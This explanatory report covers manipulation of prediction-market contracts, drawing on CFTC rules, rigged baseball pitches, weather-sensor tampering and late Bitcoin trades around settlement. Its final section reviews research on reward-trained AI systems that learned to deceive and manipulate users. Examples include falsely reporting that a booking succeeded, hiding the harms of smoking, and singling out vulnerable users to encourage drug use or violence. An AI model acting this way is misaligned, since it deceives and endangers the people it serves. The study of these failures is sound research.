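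Core Principle 3 requires an exchange to show that a contract is not readily susceptible to manipulation. CFTC staff now presume that mention markets fail this test. An exchange can still list one, but only after making what *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation* (Tupikova, 2026) calls a "heightened showing". Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* likewise reports that exchanges must address the manipulation risks before listing.

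For the contract on "tariff", the exchange could easily show that the record is reliable by naming the official recording and setting out in advance whether "tariffs" counts. It would be much harder to show that the contract resists manipulation, because the politician can settle it with one word. The exchange might rely on a trading ban for the politician and the politician's staff, a low limit on holdings, or evidence that the speech must follow a text that many people have approved. A ban and a limit would reduce the profit from manipulation, but the politician could still say the word just as easily. If they were enough to rebut the presumption, the answer under Core Principle 3 would depend partly on who may trade, much as it does under the clause about the parties' control.

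The September definition covers a contract on whether a president says "tariff" but not one on whether the president imposes a tariff. A president can choose to say the word and may also be able to impose the tariff alone, so control by one person can't be the whole reason for singling out the contracts it covers. The two acts differ mostly in their consequences. Imposing a tariff to win a bet would affect trade, prices and the president's political prospects, whereas adding a word to a speech usually has no effect beyond the bet. Attending an event or greeting another guest often has just as little effect.

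The presumption is therefore a reasonable shortcut, but it will sometimes be wrong. A central banker may have strong reasons not to say "recession" just to settle a contract, because the word can move financial markets. A contract on whether a celebrity will change their hairstyle would fall outside the definition, though the celebrity could easily settle it without anyone suspecting a bet.

### The December 2026 rule

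The special rule is narrower than Core Principle 3. It allows the CFTC to block an event contract as contrary to the public interest if the contract involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or a similar activity that the agency has identified by rule. The CFTC first implemented this power in 2011 with Regulation 40.11. The law firm Cahill notes that the regulation banned contracts in the five named categories without defining the categories or specifically requiring the public-interest analysis that the statute calls for. Nearly every attempt to apply the regulation led to a dispute.

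In one such dispute, the CFTC tried to stop Kalshi from offering contracts on which party would control Congress. A federal judge ruled against the agency in 2024, finding that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity. Earlier that year the CFTC had proposed treating every contract in the named categories as contrary to the public interest. It withdrew the proposal in February 2026, saying it needed to reconsider in light of state regulatory action and litigation over its authority.

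The rule approved in December replaces the automatic ban with two steps. First, the CFTC decides whether a contract involves one of the activities. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, reports that a contract does so only if an occurrence in that activity determines how the contract settles. A contract on whether two countries go to war would therefore count as involving war, but one on whether a president says "war" would not, because its settlement would depend on the speech.

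In the second step, the CFTC decides whether the contract is contrary to the public interest, using factors in a new Appendix F to Part 40 of its regulations. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the agency will weigh benefits such as hedging and price discovery against the risks of manipulation and inside information. A review must begin within 10 days of listing and can last up to 90 days. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register.

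The final rule distinguishes broad sports outcomes from individual actions during a game, where manipulation is more of a risk. The June proposal explains this distinction more fully. DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming* quotes its reasoning that the result of a whole game usually depends on many contributions, and "no individual participant has determinative capacity to affect settlement".

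Determinative capacity is a participant's ability to decide, by their own conduct, how a contract settles. A pitcher can decide a contract on whether the first pitch misses the strike zone, but not one on which team wins. The proposal put contracts on final scores, season-long statistics and progress through a tournament among those least likely to raise concerns. It cited the difficulty of manipulating them, their objective settlement data and the useful information in their prices. It was much less favourable to contracts on injuries and to micro-bets, which settle on a single moment of play.

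A contract that is hard to manipulate can still fail the public-interest review. The June proposal treated contracts on roulette and other games of random chance as uninformative and therefore likely to be contrary to the public interest. The reverse can happen too, since the review doesn't apply to most of the contracts that one person can easily settle:

| Contract | Do the parties control the event? | Core Principle 3 | Public-interest review |
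|---|---|---|---|
| Rain at an official station | No | Applies; the main risk is to the record | Doesn't apply |
| "Tariff" in a speech | Only if the speaker trades | Applies; staff presume a risk of manipulation | Doesn't apply |
| The final score of a game | Not unless enough players or officials trade | Applies; staff see less risk | Applies; favours broad outcomes |
| A player's injury | Possibly, if the player or an opponent trades | Applies; staff see heightened risk | Applies; the June proposal was unfavourable |
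| A fair roulette spin | No | Applies; hard to manipulate without cheating | Applies; the June proposal was unfavourable |

DeFi Rate reports that the June proposal excluded awards such as the Nobel Prizes and Academy Awards from its definition of "gaming" because panels decide them by judgment. The Norwegian Nobel Committee has five members, so three of them can choose the winner of the Peace Prize. Under the proposal's definition, the CFTC would not reach the question of determinative capacity for a contract on that prize, and only Core Principle 3 would protect traders against manipulation.

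### The case for the new rule and against it

The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, called the final rule a "durable, transparent framework". Its main advantage over the 2011 regulation is that exchanges can find out in advance which features count against a contract. Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer* reports that the agency expects shorter reviews and fewer disputes about which contracts the special rule covers. The CFTC also argues that event contracts produce useful forecasts and let people hedge risks that no other financial instrument covers. Banning a whole category of contracts would lose those benefits even where manipulation was unlikely.

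Many state gambling regulators object to the CFTC overseeing sports contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* says that many states have tried to regulate these contracts as gambling, and that sports reportedly account for more than 85% of trading volume on Kalshi. Gayed reports that, according to the final rule, customers traded about $6 billion of sports contracts in December 2025, through 1.55 million accounts. If the states are right, the CFTC is using a test designed for financial markets to supervise bookmaking. But their objection is mainly about who should regulate the contracts, and moving a contract to a state-licensed sportsbook wouldn't make a referee's decision harder to rig.

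Determinative capacity is also too high a threshold. It suggests complete control, but partial influence can be enough to make manipulation profitable. In the baseball example, the pitcher could not determine the result of the game but could still raise the chance of a loss by 15 percentage points. Manipulating a broad outcome like this earns less per contract, but a popular contract allows larger bets, which can more than make up for the difference. If the pitcher could buy only 1,000 contracts on the first pitch but 100,000 on the game, he would gain an average of about $600 by fixing the pitch and about $15,000 by trying to lose the game.

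A focus on individuals also misses people who act together. Three or four players may be able to decide a game that none of them could decide alone, like the coalitions of voters in the earlier calculations. The March advisory mentions small groups, but mainly where the group's own action settles the contract. A conspiracy within a large team is harder than that to foresee from the contract's terms.

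Manipulating a broad outcome can also take little sacrifice and be hard to detect. In basketball, players on a strong team can deliberately win by less than expected, which is called point shaving. They give up little because they still win the game, and a few missed shots look ordinary. A contract on the winner would be fairly safe from point shaving, but a contract on the margin of victory would not, although both depend on the whole team's performance over the whole game.

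A strict rule against control by a few people could block useful contracts. The 12 voting members of the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates have complete control over its decisions. Businesses have good reasons to hedge those decisions, and futures tied to the Fed's policy rate have traded for decades. Much of the protection against manipulation comes from the officials' trading restrictions, public scrutiny and the enormous consequences of a dishonest vote. Few podcast guests face similar constraints, but a rule that considered only how many people decide an outcome would treat them and the Fed officials roughly the same.

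The special rule's categories are a poor guide to which contracts can be manipulated. Congress chose them partly because it objected to gambling and to profiting from violence. But the CFTC has now written its most detailed factors for those categories. Contracts on speeches, attendance and awards depend on the general wording of Core Principle 3, guidance designed mostly for ordinary futures, and staff advisories. Staff use advisories to tell exchanges how they read the law, but advisories don't have the force of a regulation. KPMG's *Prediction Markets CFTC Proposal on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) notes that later rules may address the core principles.

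Until then, the exchange that wants to list a mention market also argues that nobody can easily manipulate it. The September presumption requires the exchange to argue this more convincingly, but CFTC staff still have to judge the argument from the exchange's own account of who could influence the event.

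## What has happened when traders could affect the outcome, and does barring them work?

An exchange that wants to list a contract on a speech or a pitch has to argue that people won't rig it. In several cases since 2025, some people changed the event itself, others appear to have tampered with the record of it, and in the most lucrative case traders moved the price that decided who got paid.

### Changing the event

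On October 30, 2025, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase held its quarterly earnings call. Traders had bet on which words people would say during it, on Kalshi and Polymarket, a rival market that records its trades on a public blockchain. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended the call by listing "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." The words were part of an $84,000 betting market.

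Under the profit condition from earlier, N × Δp > C + F, manipulation is profitable when the number of contracts times the change in probability exceeds the cost of acting plus the expected penalty. Armstrong's cost of acting was almost zero, since the list took a few seconds and made no difference to Coinbase's business. He also didn't need to own a contract to affect other people's bets. Making manipulation unprofitable therefore can't protect traders from someone who settles a contract as a joke.

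A baseball case involved more money and lasted much longer. In November 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York announced charges against Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz in *Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged in Sports Betting* (2025). Prosecutors alleged that Clase had been agreeing on particular pitches with gamblers since about May 2023. They said he often rigged the first pitch to a batter and threw many of the pitches into the dirt so the umpire would call a ball. According to prosecutors, the gamblers bet on the speed and type of his pitches and won at least $400,000.

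Ortiz allegedly joined in June 2025 and agreed to throw one deliberate ball in each of two games. The gamblers promised each pitcher $5,000 for the first rigged pitch and $7,000 for the second. Bets on the two pitches won at least $60,000, which would leave the gamblers about $36,000 after the bribes.

On December 7, 2026, a federal jury convicted Clase on all four counts, according to Inquisitr's *Brooklyn jury finds Guardians' Emmanuel Clase guilty on all 4 conspiracy counts* (2026). The jury convicted Ortiz of a money laundering conspiracy but acquitted him of the three other charges, according to the Associated Press report *Guardians pitchers Clase, Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026).

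The gamblers used online sportsbooks rather than event contracts, but the incentive is the same as for the pitcher in the earlier example.

### Changing the record

Polymarket offers contracts on the daily temperature in Paris, which depend on a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On April 6 and April 15, 2026, its readings jumped in the evening and quickly fell again. Betting on each day's temperature was more than double the usual volume, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The crypto news outlet DL News reports that a handful of new Polymarket accounts won big bets on those two days. A story on the news site Newswav puts the winnings at $34,000.

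France's weather agency, Météo-France, filed a complaint with the airport police, citing physical findings on one of its instruments and an analysis of the data. This evidence makes tampering a much better explanation than strange weather. The complaint doesn't establish who did it or how, and the popular theory that somebody used a hair dryer is unverified.

A trader can't heat the air over Paris, but may be able to heat one sensor in a few minutes. If the contract had settled on the median of five stations, a trader would have had to tamper with at least three to be sure of controlling the result.

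People who compile a record by hand can also change it. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, publishes a map of the fighting in Ukraine, and Polymarket has used it to settle contracts on whether Russia would capture particular towns. In November 2025 the institute said that somebody had made an unauthorised edit to the map overnight. The institute removed the edit before the next day's work began. The edit coincided with the deadline for a contract on the town of Myrnohrad, which is suspicious but doesn't prove that whoever made it had a bet or was working for someone who did.

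### Knowing the words without choosing them

Gabriel Perez, the White House teleprompter operator, made his money from early knowledge. Renshaw (2026) reports for Reuters that he traded contracts on the president's words between December 2025 and February 2026, and that his settlement with the CFTC includes a three-year trading ban on top of the repayment and fine described earlier. According to the gambling news site ON360's *Ex-White House Teleprompter Operator to Pay $172K Over Kalshi Trump Bets* (2026), he profited on 39 of 43 contracts. He did not profit on the other four, which is consistent with his having no control over what the president actually said.

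Akin Gump describes two other cases. The government alleges that an Army soldier used classified information to trade on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that a Google engineer used internal data to trade on the company's "Year in Search" rankings. Both are accused of misusing early knowledge, whether or not they could also have affected the event.

Perez didn't need to influence the president's speeches, so making them harder to influence wouldn't have stopped him. Keeping the script secret, or keeping the people who handle it out of the market, might have stopped him.

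### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

The most detailed evidence of manipulation comes from a Polymarket contract on the price of Bitcoin. It pays $1 if the price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start, and a new window opens every five minutes. Until August 2026, the contract settled on a single reading of an index that combines prices from many exchanges. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* investigates whether contract holders traded Bitcoin in the last few seconds of a window to change that reading.

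Even in a market as large as Bitcoin's, a fairly small push could decide the result when the price was close to where it had started. In the median window, people traded only about $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, and about 105,000 of the one-dollar contracts. The median change in Bitcoin's price over five minutes was less than 0.07%.

The researchers combined Binance's trading records with more than 60 million trades from Polymarket's public blockchain. They compared the period from July to early October 2025, before Polymarket launched its short-term Bitcoin contracts, with the eight weeks after the five-minute contract opened on February 12, 2026.

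They then divided each five-minute window into 30 ten-second slices. After the contract opened, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance became 50% larger in the last slice, relative to earlier slices and the period before the launch. About a tenth of the price movement in that slice reversed over the next ten seconds, which had not happened before the launch. Price moves caused by real news tend to last, so a quick reversal suggests that someone was pushing the price for another reason.

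In about 6% of windows, the contract traded between 40 and 60 cents just before the end, so a push was especially likely to change the result. The late imbalance grew 3.9 times as much in these windows as in the others, and about a quarter of the price movement reversed.

To find the windows where manipulation was most likely, the researchers calculated a score:

push intensity = |net buying in the last 10 seconds| ÷ median |net buying| in the first 25 slices

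Net buying means purchases of Bitcoin minus sales, and the vertical bars denote its absolute value. A typical window scores about 0.9. The researchers labelled the top tenth as manipulated: 1,613 windows with scores of at least 16.11. The score doesn't use the contract's price or result, so they weren't selecting windows in which the underdog had won.

The table shows how often the underdog won in ordinary windows and in windows with a large late push in its favour. The last two columns cover August 14 to October 31, 2026, when the contract settled on a 60-second average price instead of a single reading.

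| Favourite's price before the end | Single reading: ordinary window | Single reading: push for underdog | Average price: ordinary window | Average price: push for underdog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41.4% | 65.4% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| 60–70 cents | 29.1% | 68.3% | 32.9% | 16.0% |
| 70–80 cents | 17.7% | 54.3% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| 80–90 cents | 8.7% | 54.4% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| 90 cents or more | 1.0% | 34.2% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

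Under the old rule, a favourite priced at 90 cents or more lost 1% of the time in ordinary windows, but 34% of the time when a large push went against it. If we treat that difference as the effect of the push, Δp is about 0.33. Suppose a trader who holds the underdog's contracts buys $1 million of Bitcoin and later sells it at a price 0.05% lower, for a loss of $500. Ignoring fees and penalties, the trader recovers that loss on average by holding about 1,500 contracts, a small fraction of the number traded in a typical window.

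The study classifies a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met this definition. They made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and almost nothing in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows, and market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million.

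These profits are weaker evidence than they look. If we pick wallets because they won in certain windows, the group will show a profit in those windows even if its traders were only lucky, and lucky traders would roughly break even in other windows. The win rates don't prove intent either, since a large purchase of Bitcoin raises the price whatever the buyer's motive.

Hedging is the most obvious innocent explanation, but it seems to fit this trading poorly. A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts might buy Bitcoin to offset the risk. But when one side is almost certain to win, the contract's value barely responds to Bitcoin's price, so a market maker has almost nothing to hedge. Yet about half of the large pushes in such windows went against the favourite. A market maker would also normally hedge gradually as the risk built up, whereas this trading came in a burst at the very end.

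The change in the settlement rule is better evidence of the motive, because people trading on news about Bitcoin would have had no reason to change their timing in response. Polymarket announced the change on July 30, 2026, a month after the researchers posted the first version of their study. Under the new rule, the settlement price is a 60-second average, so a push in the last ten seconds moves it by only a sixth as much. The late imbalance fell from 30% above its old level in the 79 days before the change to 13% above it in the 79 days after the 60-second rule began. The late trading no longer had a detectable effect on Bitcoin's price, and large pushes stopped helping the underdog.

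The researchers found little sign that manipulators adapted by spreading their trades over the full 60 seconds. They also followed 921 wallets that met the definition of a manipulator in the 79 days before the change. Those wallets' profits in manipulated windows fell from $7.4 million to $8,000, though profits would have fallen about as much for a group of traders who had merely been lucky before the change.

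A longer contract seems to help as well. When Polymarket introduced a fifteen-minute version with the same settlement rule, the late imbalance grew by only about 7%, with no detectable reversal. In fifteen minutes, Bitcoin's price has more time to move away from its starting point, so a push of the same size is less likely to change the result.

The manipulation can also harm the Bitcoin market. Someone who buys Bitcoin to win a bet isn't acting on information about its value, so in the study's model the closing price becomes less informative. The model also predicts a more liquid market, because dealers have less reason to fear that a late buyer knows more than they do. The data fit this second prediction, as about 19% more Bitcoin was on offer near the current price on Binance near the end of windows that were close to even than in other windows. The study's evidence of harm to Bitcoin's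 price is a distortion that partly reversed within ten seconds, so the claim of a wider loss of information depends mainly on the model.

Binance's records don't identify the traders, so the researchers couldn't link a particular push on the price to the wallet that profited from it. One person may also control many wallets. The profit figures leave out fees, and Binance's price finished on the same side of the line as the official result only about 85% of the time. Even so, it's hard to think of an innocent explanation for why the late trading appeared with the contract, was strongest when a push could change the result, and largely disappeared when pushing stopped working.

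### Why price manipulation is a different problem

Earlier research on manipulation was more reassuring. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) ran laboratory markets in which some traders tried to distort the price. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, other traders anticipated the distorted orders and discounted them, so the price stayed accurate. Attempts to manipulate prices in real markets also had mostly temporary effects.

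In those laboratory markets, though, trading couldn't change what the asset was worth. If a manipulator pushed the price too high, another trader could profit by selling at that price. That trade is much less attractive when the buyer can change the outcome.

For example, suppose traders reasonably give the politician a 40% chance of saying "tariff", and the politician secretly buys contracts until the price reaches 70 cents. A trader who thinks this is too high sells a contract for 70 cents. The politician then says the word, and the trader must pay $1, losing 30 cents. The politician's purchases made the price more accurate, because they revealed something about the coming speech, but the politician had also rigged the event. A market can therefore pass a test of price accuracy even when traders can easily manipulate its outcomes.

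Even price manipulation may be harder to correct in today's markets. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market in which a wealthy trader had a biased view of the result. The trader moved the price in proportion to their share of the money in the market, and the effect lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to learn. Smart and colleagues point out that much of the older evidence comes from markets with strict limits, such as PredictIt's $3,500 per trader, whereas some newer platforms allow positions worth millions.

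Traders who manipulate a price can also change the outcome if people react to the price. A candidate who looks likely to win, for example, may attract more donations or votes. Smart and colleagues see this as a reason for caution, although researchers haven't established how much election markets affect elections.

### Barring the people who can affect an event

A trading ban is meant to reduce N to zero for anyone who can influence the outcome, and the punishment for breaking it adds to F. Everyone else can keep trading and producing a useful forecast.

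Kalshi has enforced its ban on trading by anyone with influence over an event. Akin Gump reports that it fined a candidate for governor of California $2,246.36 and a Senate candidate in Virginia $6,229.30 for trading on their own candidacies, and suspended both for five years. Taken literally, the ban would also stop every voter from trading on an election, because it applies to influence "no matter the scale." To enforce such a ban consistently, an exchange needs to set a minimum level of influence, or at least list the roles the ban covers.

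George Santos is the best-known person to have broken the rule. Kalshi reported him for trading on whether he would attend the State of the Union, according to Offenhartz (2026), in *Kalshi reported former Rep. George Santos for allegedly placing a bet*. In July 2026, the CFTC reached a settlement with Santos in its first manipulation case involving a prediction market. The agency said he "controlled" the event underlying the contract, according to the law firm Foley (2026). He agreed to repay about $17,500 in profits, pay an equal penalty and stop trading for three years. Kalshi banned him for life and fined him another $71,356, according to WNYC's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life*.

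The larger the penalty, the less often an exchange has to catch people to deter them. If the only consequences were the CFTC's repayment and penalty, someone in Santos's position would expect to profit whenever the chance of getting caught was below 50%. With Kalshi's fine added, the chance would have to be below about 16%. These figures leave out the trading bans and reputational damage, which could matter more to many people than the fines.

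Catching someone who trades on their own attendance is relatively easy, because the exchange can compare the account holder's name with the name in the contract. Baseball already prohibited players from betting on the sport, but Clase was harder to catch because other people placed the bets. He received some of the money as bribes and sometimes supplied money for the bets himself. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, he withdrew $50,000 in cash before one game and gave $15,000 of it to an associate, who bet on Ortiz's pitch.

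When associates are involved, the profit condition applies to the whole group. Everybody's bets count towards N, and a bribe only moves money from one member to another. The group therefore has to weigh its winnings only against the effort of rigging the event and the penalties that all its members risk. A larger group can place more bets, but it also contains more people who might make a mistake or talk to the police. Prosecutors say Clase's arrangement lasted about two years. Some of the charges carried sentences of up to 20 years, so he probably thought he was unlikely to get caught.

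Employment checks could make a ban easier to enforce. An exchange that knows its customers' names could compare them with lists of athletes, campaign workers or White House staff. Such a check might have flagged Perez if he traded under his own name. It wouldn't catch a friend who traded for him, and it isn't possible when the exchange has only its customers' wallet addresses.

Employers can impose their own bans, and a ban on betting on events that staff can influence would be clearer than a ban on using nonpublic information. CBS News' *Hegseth bans use of nonpublic info for bets on U.S. military ops* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has imposed the second kind for bets on military operations. His ban covers someone who bets on a raid they know is planned. But a commander who placed a bet and then decided on a raid in order to win it might argue that they had no information to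 misuse when they placed the bet.

Members of Congress have proposed both barring certain traders and banning certain contracts. The law firm Lowenstein describes a bill that would bar the president, the vice president and members of Congress from trading any event contracts. Another, the Stop Corrupt Bets Act, would ban contracts tied to elections, war and government activity for everyone. On a regulated exchange, the contract ban would be harder to evade by trading through associates, but it would also remove forecasts from markets that nobody had tried to rig.

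The known cases show that some people break trading bans and that exchanges catch some of them. We can't tell from these cases how well the bans work overall, because we don't know how many people they deter or how many trade through a friend undetected.

### Limiting the stakes and watching the trades

A stake limit reduces N for everyone, so it doesn't depend on knowing who has influence. Soon after prosecutors announced the charges against Clase and Ortiz, Major League Baseball said its authorised sportsbooks would limit bets on individual pitches to $200 and exclude them from parlays, which combine several bets for a larger payout.

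At even odds, a $200 bet on a rigged pitch wins $200, so it would take 50 winning bets to recover the $10,000 in bribes that prosecutors described for Ortiz's first pitch. The gamblers could still use 50 accounts, and the indictment describes hundreds of bets. But they would have to recruit more people or create more false accounts, which increases the cost and the risk of detection. The limit also doesn't cover offshore sportsbooks, so a group could move its bets there.

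Limits on event contracts have the same weaknesses. They also discourage honest traders from paying for research, because they restrict how much those traders can earn from it.

Surveillance increases F by making punishment more likely. It seems to work best when someone trades under their own name or suddenly bets far more than usual. The betting on Paris temperatures had several warning signs, including new accounts, unusually high volume and two strange readings in ten days. An exchange that saw such signs could delay payment until the weather agency had inspected the sensor. If the agency confirmed tampering, the exchange could settle the contracts using readings from nearby stations, and the manipulator would gain nothing even if nobody identified them.

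A manipulator who splits a bet among established accounts and rigs an ordinary-looking pitch may be almost impossible to distinguish from a lucky gambler after a single game. The exchange has to look for a pattern over time, so surveillance is more likely to stop repeated rigging than a first attempt.

### What insurance law can add

Insurers faced a similar problem long before prediction markets. In eighteenth-century Britain, people gambled by insuring the lives of strangers, and the Life Assurance Act of 1774 prohibited insurance on a life in which the buyer had no interest. Insurance law now generally requires an insurable interest, meaning the buyer must stand to lose something if the insured event happens.

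The rule changes the profit condition because the buyer has to bear the loss. If causing an event costs the buyer L dollars and the contracts pay N dollars, causing it is profitable only when

(N − L) × Δp > C + F

The electric utility from the previous section might want a contract that pays if its own plant shuts down. If a shutdown would cost it $2 million and the contracts pay $2 million, the utility gains nothing by causing one. If the contracts pay $5 million, it gains $3 million before other costs. Removing the incentive therefore requires limiting the payout to the loss, not just requiring the buyer to have some connection with the event.

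An exchange would lose most of its market if it required every trader to have an insurable interest. Speculators usually have no loss to insure, but they supply information and take the other side of hedges. The exchange could instead apply the requirement only to traders who can influence the outcome. The utility could then hold contracts up to its expected loss, while ordinary traders would face the usual limits.

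This would be less restrictive than banning the utility, which is one of the traders with the best reason to use the contract. It would also take much more work to enforce, because the exchange would have to estimate the loss and check whether the utility held contracts elsewhere. Insurers have the same difficulty when a customer exaggerates the value of a building or buys several policies on it.

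Insurable interest helps little with mention markets. A politician loses nothing by saying "tariff", so L is zero and the politician shouldn't hold any contracts that pay if the word comes up. For anyone who can decide a contract's outcome without losing anything, the insurance rule becomes an ordinary trading ban and is just as weak against trading by associates.

### Changing the contract

Polymarket's switch to an average price made manipulation less effective without requiring anyone to identify the manipulators. It reduced Δp for anyone who pushed the price in the last ten seconds, whether for themselves or for a friend, and however many wallets they used. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* suggests other changes to the contract or the trading rules, such as closing at a random moment, limiting how many contracts each trader can hold, or taxing Bitcoin trades near settlement.

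The same approach could work for other contracts whose result depends on a measurement. A temperature contract could use several sensors, and a contract on territory could require two independent maps to agree for a week. These changes make the record harder to manipulate, but they don't help when one person controls the event itself. For example, checking several transcripts of Armstrong's earnings call would have made no difference, because he did say the words on his list.

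For events like that, the exchange would have to change what people are betting on. A contract on the share of a pitcher's throws that miss the strike zone over a season would be harder to rig than one on the first pitch of tonight's game, and would give more information about the pitcher. But many gamblers want a bet that settles in the next few seconds, and an exchange that stops offering it may lose them to a competitor that still does.

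## Do AI systems learn to steer the outcomes they are rewarded on?

Training strengthens whatever behavior raises the reward, so an AI system could learn to steer an outcome without anyone intending it. Researchers have tested for this since 2020, at first in toy simulations and more recently with real users.

Their results support three claims that are easy to confuse. If the developer of the notification system sends alerts at random and clicks change, the system can steer clicks. If the training software counts those clicks as reward, training rewards steering. But showing that the trained system steers clicks because of its reward also requires a comparison, for example with the same system before training or with a version that can't raise its reward by steering clicks.

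### Learners that change their own future inputs

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports the oldest of these experiments, which used learners far simpler than a chatbot. These learners can make their own task easier by changing the data they will see later. For instance, a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by understanding its users better or by driving away the unpredictable ones.

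An incentive can exist without affecting a learner. If training scores each action only on its immediate result, a later benefit never reinforces the action that caused it. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "hidden" and wanted to know what would reveal it.

In one test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. A learner averages 0 per round if it always cooperates and loses half a point per round if it always defects. The training used only the current reward, so the learner was supposed to defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

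Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward stayed the same, but learners that had been cooperating tended to have higher scores at selection time. The method therefore copied them, and large populations often ended up cooperating.

Selection wasn't the only cause of cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward for each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher anyway. Its estimates wrongly attributed those higher rewards to the current move instead of the previous one.

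The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased the user's interest in that topic, and users came back more often if they liked the top article. Over 20 runs, selecting recommenders for accuracy made them accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests faster and further. The selected recommenders changed users' interests more than ordinary ones only when their accuracy was above 60%, and below that level they changed them less.

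These simulations show that a training method can reward steering when its designers believe it doesn't, and that simple learners will then steer. Krueger and colleagues built the ability to steer into the simulations, so the results can't establish whether real recommenders have it.

### Recommenders that change what users like

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this question in recommenders trained on long-term engagement. They simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users with tastes around 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The simulated users also drifted towards tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy.

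One recommender learned to maximise engagement at each step, and another learned to maximise it over the whole series of recommendations. The researchers scored what users chose in two ways, by the tastes users had at the time and by the tastes they had started with:

| Recommender | Engagement, by current tastes | Value of the same items, by initial tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained step by step | 5.71 | 1.99 |
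| Trained on long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |

The long-term recommender got about 30% more engagement from items that would have been worth nothing to the same users at the start. It did this by moving nearly all users' tastes to the same point. The step-by-step recommender moved their tastes in the same direction, but less far. A system can therefore change its users considerably even when its training gives it no credit for the later benefits.

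Within the simulation, this comparison supports all three claims. But Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and they warn that real settings may differ. The rule for how tastes change came from an economic theory, not from measurements of real users.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

A language model has many more ways to influence a person than a recommender that picks from a list. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Over several rounds, training made the approved answers more likely and the others less likely.

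In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users reacted badly when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often falsely claimed that the booking had succeeded, or asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The false claim is like settlement manipulation because it improves the rating without producing a booking.

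Another setting is closer to outcome manipulation. Users ask whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who try it enjoy it at first, so they rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users tried the harmful activity.

The most worrying result came from conversations that resembled therapy. Only 2% of the simulated users were designed to respond well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their drug use or violence, while giving everyone else ordinary advice. It did this even when the background information didn't describe them as gullible.

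Averages over users can miss this kind of targeting. If a chatbot completely changes the behaviour of 2% of its users and has no effect on the rest, the average change is only 2%. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to distinguish the targeting model from the original.

When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, the text nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such text may not reflect how the model arrives at an answer, so it isn't enough to determine whether the manipulation was intentional in Ward and colleagues' sense.

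Before training, the model had behaved well except in some of the smoking-style conversations, which is strong evidence that the reward caused the change. Similar training also made Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behave badly.

The weak point is the simulated users, because the researchers instructed some of them to reward bad answers. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of real users who do this would be enough to produce the effect. That seems plausible, but real people in that minority would probably rate answers much less consistently, which would make them harder for a model to pick out.

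### From simulated audiences to real people

Two projects from 2025 went some way towards answering this objection. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each text, and the models learned from the winners. In one form of the training, they also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the texts for misleading or false content. The table shows the results for this form of training, as percentages of all texts:

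| Model and task | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | Misleading or false texts before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

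El and Zou also measured populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Overall, harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou argue that competition for an audience drives this increase.

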